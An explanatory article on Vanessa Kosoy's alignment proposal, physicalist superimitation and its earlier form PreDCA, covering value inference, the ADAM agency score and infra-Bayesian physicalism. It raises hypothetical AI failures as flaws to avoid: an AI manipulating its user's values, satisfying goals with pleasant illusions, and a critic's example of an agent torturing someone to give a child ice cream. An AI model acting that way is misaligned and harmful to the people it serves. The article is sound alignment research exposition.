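# Physicalist Superimitation: Vanessa Kosoy's Proposal for an AI That Learns Its User's Values

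## What is physicalist superimitation, and how does it differ from PreDCA?

Physicalist superimitation (PSI) is a proposal for a highly capable AI that would learn its user's values and act on them. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want), presented it under that name in 2023. Kosoy is research lead at CORAL and director of AI research at ALTER, two research organizations.

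In PSI, the AI infers its user's values, rather than being given them in writing or learning them from the user's ratings of its answers. The AI considers many hypotheses about the whole universe. Within each one, it works out which computations the universe is running, looks among them for agents, identifies which agent is its user, and infers what that agent wants from how it behaves or would behave. It then uses its own, greater abilities to pursue what the user wants. PSI exists only as an informal outline, and nobody has fully formalized it, implemented it or tested it experimentally.

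A superimitator pursues the user's goal without relying on the user's methods, though the name can suggest an AI that copies an idealized version of the user's behaviour. Suppose someone wants a thriving garden but waters it too much. A plain imitator would overwater too, and an idealized imitator, which never slips or forgets a day, would overwater more consistently. A superimitator would infer that the person wants living plants, test the soil and water less. Kosoy's idea therefore differs from most work in inverse reinforcement learning, the established field of inferring goals from behaviour, where the usual aim is to perform as well as the person observed, or better only by being less erratic.

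"Physicalist" refers to the theory that PSI would use. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel describe agents whose hypotheses cover both the state of the physical world and the results of computations. They also describe a mathematical operation, the bridge transform, that determines, roughly, which computations the universe carries out.

### The theory PSI needs

PSI is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. In an interview with Will Petillo, she described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world around it and uses them to make long-term plans. This description covers humans and possible aliens as well as machines. Kosoy keeps it broad because she wants to use the theory to formalize how an AI could learn values from people, which requires the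 same mathematics to describe both the AI and the person.

Kosoy hopes to produce a proof that a given AI design is aligned, or at least a well-supported conjecture of the kind cryptographers rely on. A real machine could still be unsafe if the model's assumptions were wrong, but people could examine those assumptions. Kosoy compares this to a provably secure protocol, which doesn't protect a user who chooses a birthday as a password.

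Most of Kosoy's argument for the agenda would stand even if PSI had a fatal flaw, because a theory of agents would have other uses. It would help researchers analyse rival schemes, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and predict how experimental results carry over to larger systems and new domains. It would also supply concepts that are useful even without calculation, as "heat" and "entropy" are to engine designers. Work on the agenda has continued since 2023. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* lists a call, dated January 2026 and since closed, for researchers to work under her mentorship.

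A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does after every possible history of observations. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number that represents how much the agent wants it. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives its hypotheses before it sees any evidence. As evidence comes in, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that its hypothesis assigned to that evidence.

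The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has a very low K because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Changing the programming language shifts K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No algorithm can compute K in general.

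These pieces together give AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent and the point from which Kosoy's programme starts. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives each a weight that shrinks as its complexity grows, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward across all of them. In simplified form, it picks the policy π that maximizes

Σₕ 2^(−K(h)) · (expected reward of π if h is true),

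where h runs over the environments. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which is a precise version of Occam's razor. AIXI is uncomputable, and it carries no guarantee of doing well in any particular environment, for instance one in which a single wrong step is irreversible. Those are troubles for any theory of agents. PSI depends in addition on closing three more specific gaps.

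One problem is that AIXI's reward is a function of what it observes, while people care about things they never see. Someone may want fewer people to suffer from malaria in countries they will never visit. Rewriting this goal in terms of observations, as the expected number of people with malaria given what the agent has seen, doesn't solve the problem. That number is an average over many possible universes, so a guarantee about it may not hold in the actual one. It also depends on one agent's senses. An AI with cameras and a person with eyes have different observations, so goals defined this way give no basis for saying that the two want the same thing, which PSI requires.

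AIXI also has a privileged place in its own model of the world. Its hypotheses have the form "if I do this, I will see that", and it measures their simplicity in those terms. Physicists instead look for simplicity in the equations for fields and particles, which are short, whereas equations for the colour of every point on one observer's retina would be extremely complicated. Kosoy calls an agent like AIXI Cartesian, because it stands outside the world it models. The practical difficulty for PSI is that an AI that models the world only as a source of its own observations has no natural way to find someone else in it.

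The remaining gap is that AIXI derives ideal behaviour from a goal, whereas PSI has to infer a goal from behaviour that is far from ideal. Hutter and Shane Legg defined a measure of intelligence that gives every policy a number, but it assumes that reward arrives on a fixed channel, and its results depend heavily on the choice of programming language. PSI also has to rule out a trivial solution, because any policy, even a stone's, is optimal for the goal "do exactly what this policy does". Kosoy penalises goals for their complexity, so that a goal which merely transcribes the behaviour gets no credit.

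### The specification of 2023

Suppose those gaps closed. The simplest version of PSI then runs as follows.

1. For each hypothesis in the prior, find all the agents that exist if the hypothesis is true.
2. Among these agents, identify the user.
3. If there is no user, or more than one, discard the hypothesis.
4. Otherwise infer the user's utility function.
5. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, counting in each hypothesis the utility of that hypothesis's own user.

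The discard rule makes the AI depend heavily on the detector. If the detector failed to register the human in the true hypothesis, the AI would discard that hypothesis and plan for universes other than its own.

The AI has no separate learning step, because it chooses a whole policy at the outset, and a policy specifies what to do after every possible history. A hypothesis that conflicts with what the AI has seen no longer affects what it does next.

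To illustrate the last step, suppose the AI gives weight 0.5 to hypothesis A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to C. Two agents in C both qualify as the user, so C drops out. One policy would satisfy A's user to degree 0.8 and B's user to degree 0.2. A second policy would satisfy A's user to degree 0.5 and B's user to degree 0.9. The first scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.46 and the second scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.52, so the AI follows the second.

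The result depends on the scale of each utility function, which is arbitrary. If all of A's numbers were doubled, A's user would still make the same choices, but the first policy would win, scoring 0.86 against 0.77. Some rule has to put the possible users' utility functions on a common scale, and the five steps do not include one.

Kosoy has a different reason for thinking this way of combining hypotheses is probably not the best. It leaves no room for acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties who cannot communicate or affect one another. Each does its share because it expects the other, reasoning in the same way, to do the same. Step 5 counts the wishes of A's user only in universe A, but that user may also care what happens in universe B, and B's user may care about A. Each might accept a small loss in their own universe for a large gain in the other's, but step 5 doesn't account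 for such trades.

She therefore adds two optional steps. Along with each user's utility function, the AI infers the user's prior, meaning how likely that user would have found the various hypotheses before any evidence. Then it carries out Nash bargaining between all the possible users. This is a standard solution from game theory: among the available policies, take the one that maximizes the product

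(V₁(π) − V₁(d)) × (V₂(π) − V₂(d)) × …,

where Vᵢ(π) is the value of policy π by the i-th user's own prior and utility function, and d is the disagreement point, the policy that stands if the parties fail to agree. Kosoy takes d to be the policy that step 5 selected. Doubling one user's numbers doubles the product for every policy and leaves their ranking alone, so the bargaining itself does not suffer from the problem of units. The problem returns by way of d, though, since step 5 still has to choose it.

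These steps define what the AI should maximize, but no computer could execute them as written, because the prior ranges over an enormous space of hypotheses and its measure of simplicity is uncomputable. Kosoy hopes for a practical approximation of PSI, though she acknowledges that nobody yet knows its details. Her hope rests on a precedent from small Markov decision processes (worlds with a limited number of states, where what comes next depends only on the present state and the agent's action). There, efficient learning algorithms come close to ideal behaviour without keeping track of every hypothesis. The precedent is encouraging but weak, because those results assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, which the real world doesn't guarantee.

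### PreDCA, the version of 2022

Kosoy presented the proposal in 2022 as PreDCA, named for its three stages: Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. She later renamed it PSI.

The AI first looks for its precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have followed a different policy that would have prevented the AI's program from ever running. The engineer who started the AI is a precursor. The engineer's cat is also one, if it is enough of an agent, because it could have chewed through the power cable, and so are distant aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago. Agents that the AI brings about don't qualify, because they exist only as a result of its actions. This prevents the AI from creating a more convenient agent and serving that one instead.

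Many kinds of agent can count as precursors, so PreDCA has to classify them. Kosoy wanted a rough classifier that would label humans benign, animals and earlier AIs irrelevant, and the rest malign. She suggested several aids: how well each precursor pursues its goals, how much computing power it has, and a crude model of humans drawn from neuroscience. The AI would discard any hypothesis that contained a malign precursor. This was meant to guard against simulation hypotheses, in which the AI's observations come from a simulator with its own goals, because that simulator would be among the AI's precursors.

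The last step is assistance, in which the AI infers the utility functions of the human precursors and combines them. It uses only the people as they were before it could influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing what they want. Kosoy offered two options for combining the results across hypotheses. The AI could put the utility functions on a common scale, by a method still to be settled, or choose a policy by a vote among the hypotheses, weighted by prior probability.

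### What changed

Kosoy introduced the name PSI as a new label for PreDCA, and the core is the same. Both versions use physicalist hypotheses, a score to identify agents, and goals inferred from the user as they were before the AI influenced them. The table compares PreDCA as she first sketched it with the 2023 specification.

| | PreDCA, first sketch (2022) | PSI (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI picks out the user | Finds every agent that could have prevented its existence, then classifies them to select the humans | Looks for the agent in a short, tight loop of cause and effect with it early in its history |
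| Several candidates | Combines the goals of all the human precursors | Discards the hypothesis |
| How it scores agency | Compares a program's success at a goal with that of random policies, and subtracts the goal's complexity | Uses ADAM, a score for how well the pursuit of a simple goal explains a policy |
| How it combines hypotheses | Rescaled utility functions, or a weighted vote | Expected utility under the prior, optionally followed by Nash bargaining |

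Much of the change from the middle column to the right-hand one happened while the proposal was still called PreDCA. Soon after the first sketch, Kosoy suggested that the AI could identify its user as the nearest precursor, judged by how quickly and how fully the two affect each other. In November 2022 Martín Soto, who had written a summary and a critique of PreDCA, objected that a model of human cognition would have to be extremely precise to exclude simulators, since they could resemble humans as closely as they needed to. Kosoy replied that she no longer thought such a model was necessary. By then her rule was that any agent with a close enough causal link to the AI counts as a user, and that the AI drops any hypothesis with several users or none. She granted that some filtering remained, but of a simpler kind.

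The most substantial change is that physicalist superimitation drops the classifier. Kosoy had named the classifier among her main worries about PreDCA, because she had no concrete plan for building one and expected to need knowledge from outside computer science. Physicalist superimitation relies instead on the conjecture that an AI and a user who observe each other closely will come to believe much the same things, so a hypothesis that deceives the AI would have to convince the user too. This replaces an engineering problem with the mathematical problem of proving the conjecture, which is still open but suits a research programme that aims to prove theorems.

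The 2023 version also adds bargaining between possible users. It treats superimitation separately, which raises the question, not addressed in PreDCA, of where the AI's advantage over the user would come from. The new agency score changes the mathematics more than the idea, since both scores increase with how well a program serves a goal and decrease with the goal's complexity.

The proposal assumes a single user for simplicity. Kosoy leaves extending it to groups for later, and speculates that this may not be necessary, because an AI serving one person might find it worthwhile to cooperate with everyone who could have affected its creation.

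## How could an AI infer a person's goals and pursue them better than the person does?

Even if the AI knows its user's complete policy, it still has to infer a utility function from that policy. Any policy is compatible with any utility function, given suitable assumptions about how badly the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem.

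Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes the person's skill and biases. The AI knows only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer R from it. But every R is consistent with π, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows the policy perfectly.

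Preferring simple pairs doesn't help much either, because some absurd pairs are very simple. One combines the planner that always outputs π with a person who wants nothing. Another combines a planner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. Each takes only slightly more bits to describe than π, and no pair that fits can take many fewer, because running p on R reproduces π. A sensible account of a human, with a real goal and a list of biases, is probably longer.

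The sensible account, (p, R), also has a mirror image, (−p, −R), which describes someone who wants the opposite of everything and is wrong in exactly the opposite way about how to get it. Both accounts predict the same behaviour and take almost the same length to describe, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person who wants to be healthy and has ordinary lapses from one who wants to be ill and keeps failing at it.

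The argument is partly informal because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language specifically to make the sensible pair the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which no observation can supply.

### Scoring goals by how well the person serves them

Kosoy holds that behaviour can reveal goals. Her method assumes that a policy is evidence for a goal to the extent that it serves that goal unusually well. This is an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, though a modest one, so the remaining disagreement is about whether it is enough.

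PreDCA scored a program G against a utility function U as

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well on U as G does].

If one random policy in a thousand does as well as G, the score is about 10, and if one in a million does, it is about 20. The probability that G has the goal U is then proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well on U as G does],

which favours goals that are simple and that G serves much better than chance. Taking logarithms, the AI ranks goals by g(G|U) − K(U). A program counts as more of an agent the higher this difference is for its best-fitting goal.

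In an invented example, a person makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, and the shortest program that generates them is 300 bits long. The person's true goal takes 50 bits to state, and one random policy in 2^200 serves it as well as the person does, so the true goal scores 200 − 50 = 150. The opposite goal scores about −50, because almost every random policy serves it better than this person does. The score therefore rules out the opposite goal, which simplicity alone could not exclude.

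The goal "do what this program does" is a harder case. If random policies make each choice by coin toss, only one in 2^1000 matches all the person's choices. This contrived goal therefore scores 1000 − 300 = 700 and beats the true goal by 550 bits. One reader raised this objection to PreDCA, arguing that once a person's choices outnumber the bits needed to specify their brain, the method would conclude that they want to act exactly as that brain acts.

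This result depends on using coin tosses to generate the random policies. If shorter programs were more likely than longer ones instead, a particular 300-bit program would turn up about once in 2^300 draws, and the contrived goal would score 300 − 300 = 0.

### ADAM

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy builds this preference for short programs into the score itself. ADAM, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, gives a policy π the score

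g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum is over every policy π′ that does at least as well as π on U. M is a programming language, which fixes the prior by determining which environments count as simple. To score a candidate goal, one finds the length of the shortest program that would serve it as well as the person does, then subtracts the number of bits needed to state the goal and the prior. A high score means that the goal explains much more than it costs to write down.

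For the contrived goal, the shortest program that does as well as the person is the person's own 300-bit program. Stating the goal also takes about 300 bits, so its score is about 0. The true goal's score depends on which other programs could serve it. The table uses the invented numbers, holds the prior fixed and ignores small constants.

| Goal | Bits to state it | PreDCA's score, with coin-toss policies | ADAM, if the shortest program that does as well has 200 bits | ADAM, if an 80-bit program does as well |
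|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true goal | 50 | 150 | 150 | 30 |
| "Do what this program does" | 300 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite of the true goal | 50 | −50 | −50 | −50 |

Some properties of ADAM are easy to prove. A computable policy cannot score more than its length plus a constant, because it is itself one of the policies that do at least as well as it does. A stone's policy is very short, so a stone scores about zero. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI scores infinity, because no computable policy matches it. Changing the programming language shifts the score by at most a constant, which is an advantage over Legg and Hutter's measure.

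A policy doesn't score highly just for being complex. Coin tosses can easily produce a policy that no short program can reproduce, but Kosoy conjectures that they are very unlikely to produce an agentic one.

The last column of the table shows ADAM's main known flaw. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gave a heuristic argument that an extremely capable agent could get a low score, because explicit optimizers are short programs. A program that searches for the best way to serve U needs the bits that state U, a fixed number of bits for the search procedure, and a few more to set how long the search runs. Those last bits stay few even for an enormous search, because some simple functions grow so fast that a tiny input produces a number of steps no physical computer could complete.

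In the example, an 80-bit optimizer might use 50 bits for the goal and 30 for the search. If it does as well as the person, the true goal scores only 80 − 50 = 30. That still beats the contrived goal, but changing the programming language could shift the numbers by more than 30 bits, and the person's score would be hard to distinguish from a stone's.

Kosoy agreed, and said she expects the version with unlimited computing power to be only a toy model. A realistic version would have to count computing time as well as program length. She had already sketched a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so searching 2^n possibilities adds about n bits. On that measure, an 80-bit program that searches 2^200 policies comes to about 280 bits. That is more than a fast 200-bit program, so the true goal's score goes back up to 150. This doesn't settle whether ADAM's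 other properties would survive the change.

Researchers can already compute some measures of this general kind. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues adapt a method from inverse reinforcement learning and give algorithms for calculating their measure in causal models and Markov decision processes. It works with a known utility function or with a class of candidate functions. PSI needs a much broader measure, because its AI has to score any program that a hypothetical universe might run.

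### Does the best policy fix the goal?

Even a good way of scoring goals might rank several near the top, and an AI that picked the wrong one could do harm. Kosoy therefore asks how far a policy determines the goal behind it.

Kosoy starts with the case in which the AI knows the person's prior, since behaviour alone can't fully separate what people believe from what they want. Someone who never insures their house may think a fire unlikely, or may not much mind losing the house. Halving a probability and doubling the stakes leaves every decision the same. When the prior and the utility function are both unknown, she suggests trying to recover only their product. But the simplest version of PSI needs the user's utility function by itself, because it combines that function with the AI's own prior.

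Kosoy conjectured that, if the prior is known, an ideal policy determines its utility function almost uniquely. Under this conjecture, if the same policy is AIXI's policy for two computable utility functions, the two functions are "locally equivalent". This means that for any history, once enough of it has passed, the functions differ only by a scale factor and an added constant across all possible continuations. She did not require full equality because a few small rewards might be too slight to change any decision.

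The conjecture is false. A reader asked whether one could slightly alter the utility function somewhere far from anything the optimal policy does. In Go, for example, making one bizarre losing position a little worse wouldn't change how to win. Kosoy replied with a counterexample in which the utility of everything that follows an action the policy never chooses is set to zero. The policy is still optimal, but the two utility functions differ completely after that action.

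She proposed several repairs:

- Let utility depend only on what the agent observes, and not on its actions.
- Use a restricted class called instrumental reward functions.
- Compare the two utility functions only on histories that the policy can actually produce.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions that it would never take.

Another reader then found a counterexample to the first repair. An agent has two buttons and two lights, and two utility functions depend only on the length of the initial unbroken run of the first light. If the first button usually turns on the first light, always pressing it is best for both utility functions, even though they value long runs differently enough that they are not locally equivalent. This policy is very simple, so its ADAM score is low. The reader suspected the problem would persist for highly agentic policies but found it hard to construct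 an example.

Comparing only the histories that the policy produces would avoid Kosoy's counterexample, but she doubts that this is enough for superimitation. A superimitator will do things the person would not, so it needs to know how the person would value the results. Requiring the policy to be optimal even after actions it never takes would supply that information, but Kosoy does not know how to extend this requirement to imperfect agents, including all humans.

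PSI may not need such strict uniqueness. It would be enough if the best policy for each plausible goal were also nearly the best for the other plausible goals, so that a mistake about the goal did little damage. Kosoy conjectured something like this before she defined ADAM. She came to think her formal statement was wrong, though another version might be true.

### Where the AI's advantage comes from

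A proof that a goal can be inferred from ideal behaviour would still not give a superimitator. The inference is presumably exact only for a user who is already optimal, and the AI cannot improve on such a user. The AI could do better than a suboptimal user, but it may be slightly wrong about the goal, and that error could cancel the gain. So the theory has to specify what advantage the AI has over the user. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers several possibilities.

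The AI might have more inputs and outputs than the user. Each of its possible actions and observations would correspond to one of the user's, but the AI could make finer distinctions. It would then judge its own experiences by the user's utility function. This is a problem because an AI having the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves is different from the person enjoying themselves.

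Alternatively, the AI could act alongside the user, watching everything the user sees and does. This resembles cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot work towards the person's goal, except that the AI would know the user's whole policy in advance. But if the goal concerns only what the user observes, the AI could satisfy it by supplying pleasant illusions. It is also unclear how an AI could observe everything a person sees and does.

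Kosoy hopes that a better theory of values, in which goals concern the world and not just observations, would remove the trouble with substitute experiences and illusions. Even so, she finds both mechanisms disappointing, because an AI that outperformed its user only by having more cameras and motors might be unable to compete with rival systems that could also think better.

In Kosoy's preferred mechanism, the AI outperforms the user by having more computing power. She draws on her theory of metacognitive agents, which can run programs and learn from the outputs as well as act on the outside world. The AI could run the user's computations faster, or run computations that the user cannot.

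This offers a way to avoid the dilemma about optimal users. Consider a chess player who looks three moves ahead and always makes the best choice that search allows. The player is optimal for that amount of computing, so the goal of winning should be easy to infer, yet a machine that looks twenty moves ahead can serve the same goal much better. In the mathematics, the user and the AI would both approach the ability to run every computation, but the AI would approach it faster. Nobody has yet proved a theorem of this kind. It would require a version of ADAM that counts computing time, which is also needed to answer the objection about short optimizers.

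The chess player makes only one kind of mistake, stopping the search too soon, but human errors can be systematic. The gardener who overwaters achieves the goal "keep the soil wet" very well, and that goal may also be simpler to state than "keep the plants alive", so a score that rewards simplicity and success could favor the wrong goal. The AI might still infer the right one, because a policy also specifies what the gardener would do in situations that never arise. If the gardener would water less on learning that wet roots were killing the plants, then "keep the soil wet" explains the policy badly.

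### Do people have utility functions?

Many critics object that humans are too inconsistent to have a utility function, so the AI would be looking for something that doesn't exist. They can cite a large body of behavioural economics research on irrational choices.

Kosoy finds this unconvincing. She suspects that much of the research doesn't replicate, but her main point is that people recognize irrational behaviour as irrational and tend to change it when they learn about it, unless the error is too small to bother with. She therefore attributes such lapses to limited computing power, limited information or noise, rather than to what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people often agree about who is being irrational, but they conclude that humans share normative assumptions, which an AI would have to get from somewhere.

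She also argues that the objection undermines itself when raised about alignment. Asking whether an AI is safe or good, or which design people ought to choose, already assumes that people have fairly well-defined values. That assumption is an approximation, but so is the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

The comparison with the sun is of limited help because astronomers know that the sun's fuzzy edge barely affects its centre of mass, but nobody has measured how much human inconsistency would change an inferred utility function. Even if people have roughly defined values, PSI also needs a utility function that is much shorter to describe than the behaviour it explains, because otherwise its ADAM score will be low.

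*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar measure, the complexity of an agent's behaviour minus that of the simplest utility function that fits it, and doubts that humans would score highly. On this view, human behaviour comes from a collection of evolved adaptations, and even the simplest utility function that fits people's decisions may not be much shorter than a list of those adaptations.

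Some people suggest that a human is several agents in one, or an agent whose preferences change over time. Kosoy accepts that the theory may have to be extended to such cases, though she thinks the parts may also cooperate well enough to behave like a single agent. She starts with the simplest model, a person with one goal, and would complicate it only once researchers understand it well and can see that it fails. She doesn't expect philosophical argument to settle the matter, and would rather develop the theory and compare it with what cognitive science finds about people.

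## How would the AI find its user in the world?

ADAM scores a whole policy, which covers every situation a person could face, but a camera records only the situations that arose. An AI that had watched someone for years might still be unable to predict what that person would do in a flood or with ten times the money.

The AI would also need a boundary between the person and their surroundings. A person's input could be the light that falls on the retina, the electrical signals that reach the brain, or only the signals that reach the cortex. Inner speech could count as part of the person's thinking or as one of their actions. Even if the designers settled on a boundary, they would still need a way to identify it to the AI. If they wired sensors to the user's muscles, the AI might learn to track the sensors instead of the muscles.

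Kosoy proposes treating the user as a program that the universe runs. A program has a definite response to every input, including inputs it never receives, and it can be defined without mentioning sensors. The AI needs a precise test for whether a given universe runs a given program. Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), which Kosoy and Appel published with proofs in November 2021, contains such a test.

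### Judging beliefs by the worst case

IBP builds on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to act when none of an agent's hypotheses describes the world completely. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one an ordinary Bayesian agent holds, and judges each policy by the distribution under which that policy does worst.

Suppose the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6, and the agent can't narrow it down. An outdoor picnic is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains, while an indoor picnic is worth 5 either way. At worst, the outdoor picnic has an expected value of 4, so the agent stays indoors. An agent that took the middle of the range, 0.4, would expect 6 and go out.

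In Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains why averaging over hypotheses isn't good enough. An agent might see one bit a day, with a pattern it could learn on even days, while all its hypotheses are wrong about the odd days. A Bayesian agent may then fail to learn the even days too, because a hypothesis that is right about them can lose weight for its mistakes on the odd ones. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the odd days unspecified. As long as the true environment is in its set of possible environments, its expected utility is at least what it calculated for the worst case.

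An AI that is part of the universe it models is always in this position, because it can't hold a full description of something larger than itself.

### Testing whether a program runs

A hypothesis in IBP is a joint belief about the possible histories of the universe and the possible outputs of programs. It can describe the universe in any terms, such as particles or fields. Some programs never halt, but the theory can assign them an output anyway, because no evidence will ever contradict that output.

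The two parts can depend on each other. Someone who starts a long calculation on a computer doesn't know the result or what number the screen will show, but does know that the two will match. The test for whether a program runs relies on this kind of link. It checks whether the world would look different if the program's output were different.

Suppose a program P outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit exactly when P outputs 1. If P's output changed, the lamp would change, so this universe runs P. If the lamp instead stayed lit regardless of P's output, nothing in the universe would depend on P, so the lamp would give no reason to think that P is running.

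In an intermediate case, a lamp might light with probability 0.9 if P outputs 1 and 0.2 if P outputs 0. If an agent has no prior view about P's output, Kosoy and Appel's theorem implies that the chance that P is not running is at most 1 − (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3.

The test needs the sets of distributions. If the agent were already certain of P's output, it would have no alternative to compare that output with, and the test would count P as running everywhere. With a single distribution over outputs, almost every program would similarly seem to be running all the time.

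The bridge transform generalizes this test. For each possible history, it adds a set of "open" outputs, which are the combinations of program outputs that the physical facts don't rule out. If every combination in the set gives P the same output, P is running. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) uses 7 × 9 as an example. The universe runs this calculation if the physical facts allow only one answer, for instance because someone has laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

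The original transform accepts every way of adding these sets that meets two conditions:

1. The actual outputs must be among the open ones.
2. Changing the outputs in any way, while leaving the physical facts alone, must give a result that the original hypothesis allowed. Changes that lead outside the open set don't count.

If the lamp that follows P is lit, P must be running. If P were not running, both of its outputs would be open, so condition 2 would let P's output change to 0 while the lamp stayed lit, which the hypothesis doesn't allow. For the lamp that is always lit, the hypothesis does allow this, so P need not be running.

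### Does the test detect the right thing?

Martín Soto objected that the test can detect information about a program's output even when the universe isn't running the program. He imagined two programs that examine the same mathematical theory. One looks for a model of the theory, a structure in which all its axioms hold, which would show that the theory is consistent. The other looks for a contradiction. If either succeeds, the other can't. Suppose a computer runs only the search for a model. Changing the output of the search for a contradiction would still change what the computer finds, so the universe would count as running both programs under the test.

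This would matter a lot if the extra program contained a person, so Soto imagined a program that simulates someone in a room who gets an electric shock if a contradiction turns up. The program outputs only whether the person screams. An ordinary computer looking for a model would also determine that output, so it might seem to be simulating a person in pain.

Kosoy replied that a real or simulated person involves many other computations, including everything the person does along the way. The ordinary computer settles only one bit, so the bridge transform would not find a person there. Soto accepted this. The test still doesn't check what a machine physically executes, but PSI may not need it to. PSI needs to find minds, and a mind involves computing far more facts than a single yes or no. IBP also deliberately treats programs that always behave alike as the same, so an exact software copy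 of a person would count as that person.

In IBP, an agent's utility depends only on which programs run and what they output. The AI and its user can therefore have goals about the same things, even though they have different senses. In these terms, wanting a garden means wanting the universe to run the computations that make up a garden. Filan asked whether such an agent could prefer a real thing to a perfect simulation of it, and Kosoy said it could not. IBP therefore can't express a user's preference for the real thing.

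### The monotonicity principle

A more serious problem with the original IBP was its monotonicity principle, which meant an agent could never prefer that fewer computations be run.

With the lamp that is always lit, the two conditions allow P either to run or not to run. If P is running, only its actual output is possible, so condition 2 has no change to test. The original transform can therefore establish that a program runs, but not that it doesn't. An agent that wants P not to run and judges by the worst case must assume that P is already running, so nothing it does can improve its worst case.

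Kosoy and Appel allowed this because any description of the world may leave out detail. A description in terms of tennis balls leaves out atoms, and one in terms of quantum fields might leave out something smaller that runs further programs. They wanted a more detailed description to narrow the agent's beliefs without ever overturning them.

For such an agent, the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world full of misery can never make things worse. These consequences are hard to accept because people do want some things not to happen, suffering above all. If PSI translated a user's goals into this framework, it would ignore the user's wish that certain computations not be run.

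Kosoy and Appel thought the damage might be small in practice, because an AI would seldom have a reason to create suffering when it could create something good instead. But they found one exception. An AI that served several people might compromise by building each of them a separate world, and Alice's world might contain things that Bob considers atrocities.

A critic on the forum LessWrong argued that the trouble follows naturally from infra-Bayesianism itself, not just from IBP, given the moral assumption that the badness of repeating exactly the same suffering grows more slowly than the number of repetitions. IBP makes an extreme version of this assumption, since it gives no meaning to the number of identical copies. Kosoy's reason is that nobody can say where one copy ends and another begins. For example, a computer that does every step twice to catch errors could count as running one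 copy or two.

The critic imagined an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, so it supposes that the insides of quarks already contain vast numbers of copies of this torture, and one more makes almost no difference. It doesn't suppose that quarks contain copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because that would be good. The agent therefore chooses to create and torture the person so that the child gets the ice cream.

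Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be running out of sight. IBP did allow that, so that hypotheses would behave a certain way when someone adds detail to them. She conjectured that this behavior would matter for learning, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether it was necessary. The critic had therefore found a real fault in the original IBP, but a different bridge transform could remove it.

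### The remedy of 2025

Kosoy first sketched such a transform in short posts. Ogren, who is married to Kosoy and credits her with the mathematics, worked it out in April 2025.

The new transform compares the possibilities that the original one accepts. When two of them agree on the physical facts and the actual outputs, the one that leaves more outputs open ranks higher in what is called the information order. The new transform keeps only the highest-ranked possibilities, then adds whatever condition 2 requires. In effect, a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

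| | Lamp that follows P | Lamp that is always lit |
|---|---|---|
| Could P be running? | Yes | Yes |
| Could P not be running? | No | Yes |
| Result of the original transform | P runs | Undecided |
| Result of the 2025 transform | P runs | P does not run |

Ogren proves that, for finite sets of outputs and physical states, the new transform always gives a coherent belief about which programs run. Applying the transform to a belief that is already coherent returns the same belief, so it can produce every coherent belief, including beliefs that certain programs are not running. An agent can now want suffering not to occur and act accordingly.

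The change has a drawback. Making a hypothesis more specific can now introduce a possibility that the vaguer hypothesis excluded, which never happened under the original transform. Suppose a hypothesis allows P to have any output and links no output to the physical world. Under the new transform, P counts as not running. If the hypothesis also specifies that P outputs 1, P counts as running, although nothing physical has changed.

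In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered a similar fix, also based on keeping the highest-ranked possibilities, but set it aside because they expected it to interfere with learning. Whether this kind of fix does interfere is still an open question. Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory for physicalist agents the biggest hole in IBP. Nobody has shown that the new transform is the only one with the right properties, either. Kosoy still believes that an agent can learn that a program is running but can never confidently learn that it isn't. If so, an AI could now try to prevent suffering but could never be sure it had succeeded.

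### From programs to agents

The bridge transform produces a vast collection of running programs, most of which are nothing like a person. PSI would use ADAM to find the agents among them. Together, the bridge transform and ADAM would form an agent detector, which takes a hypothesis about the universe and returns the agents in it.

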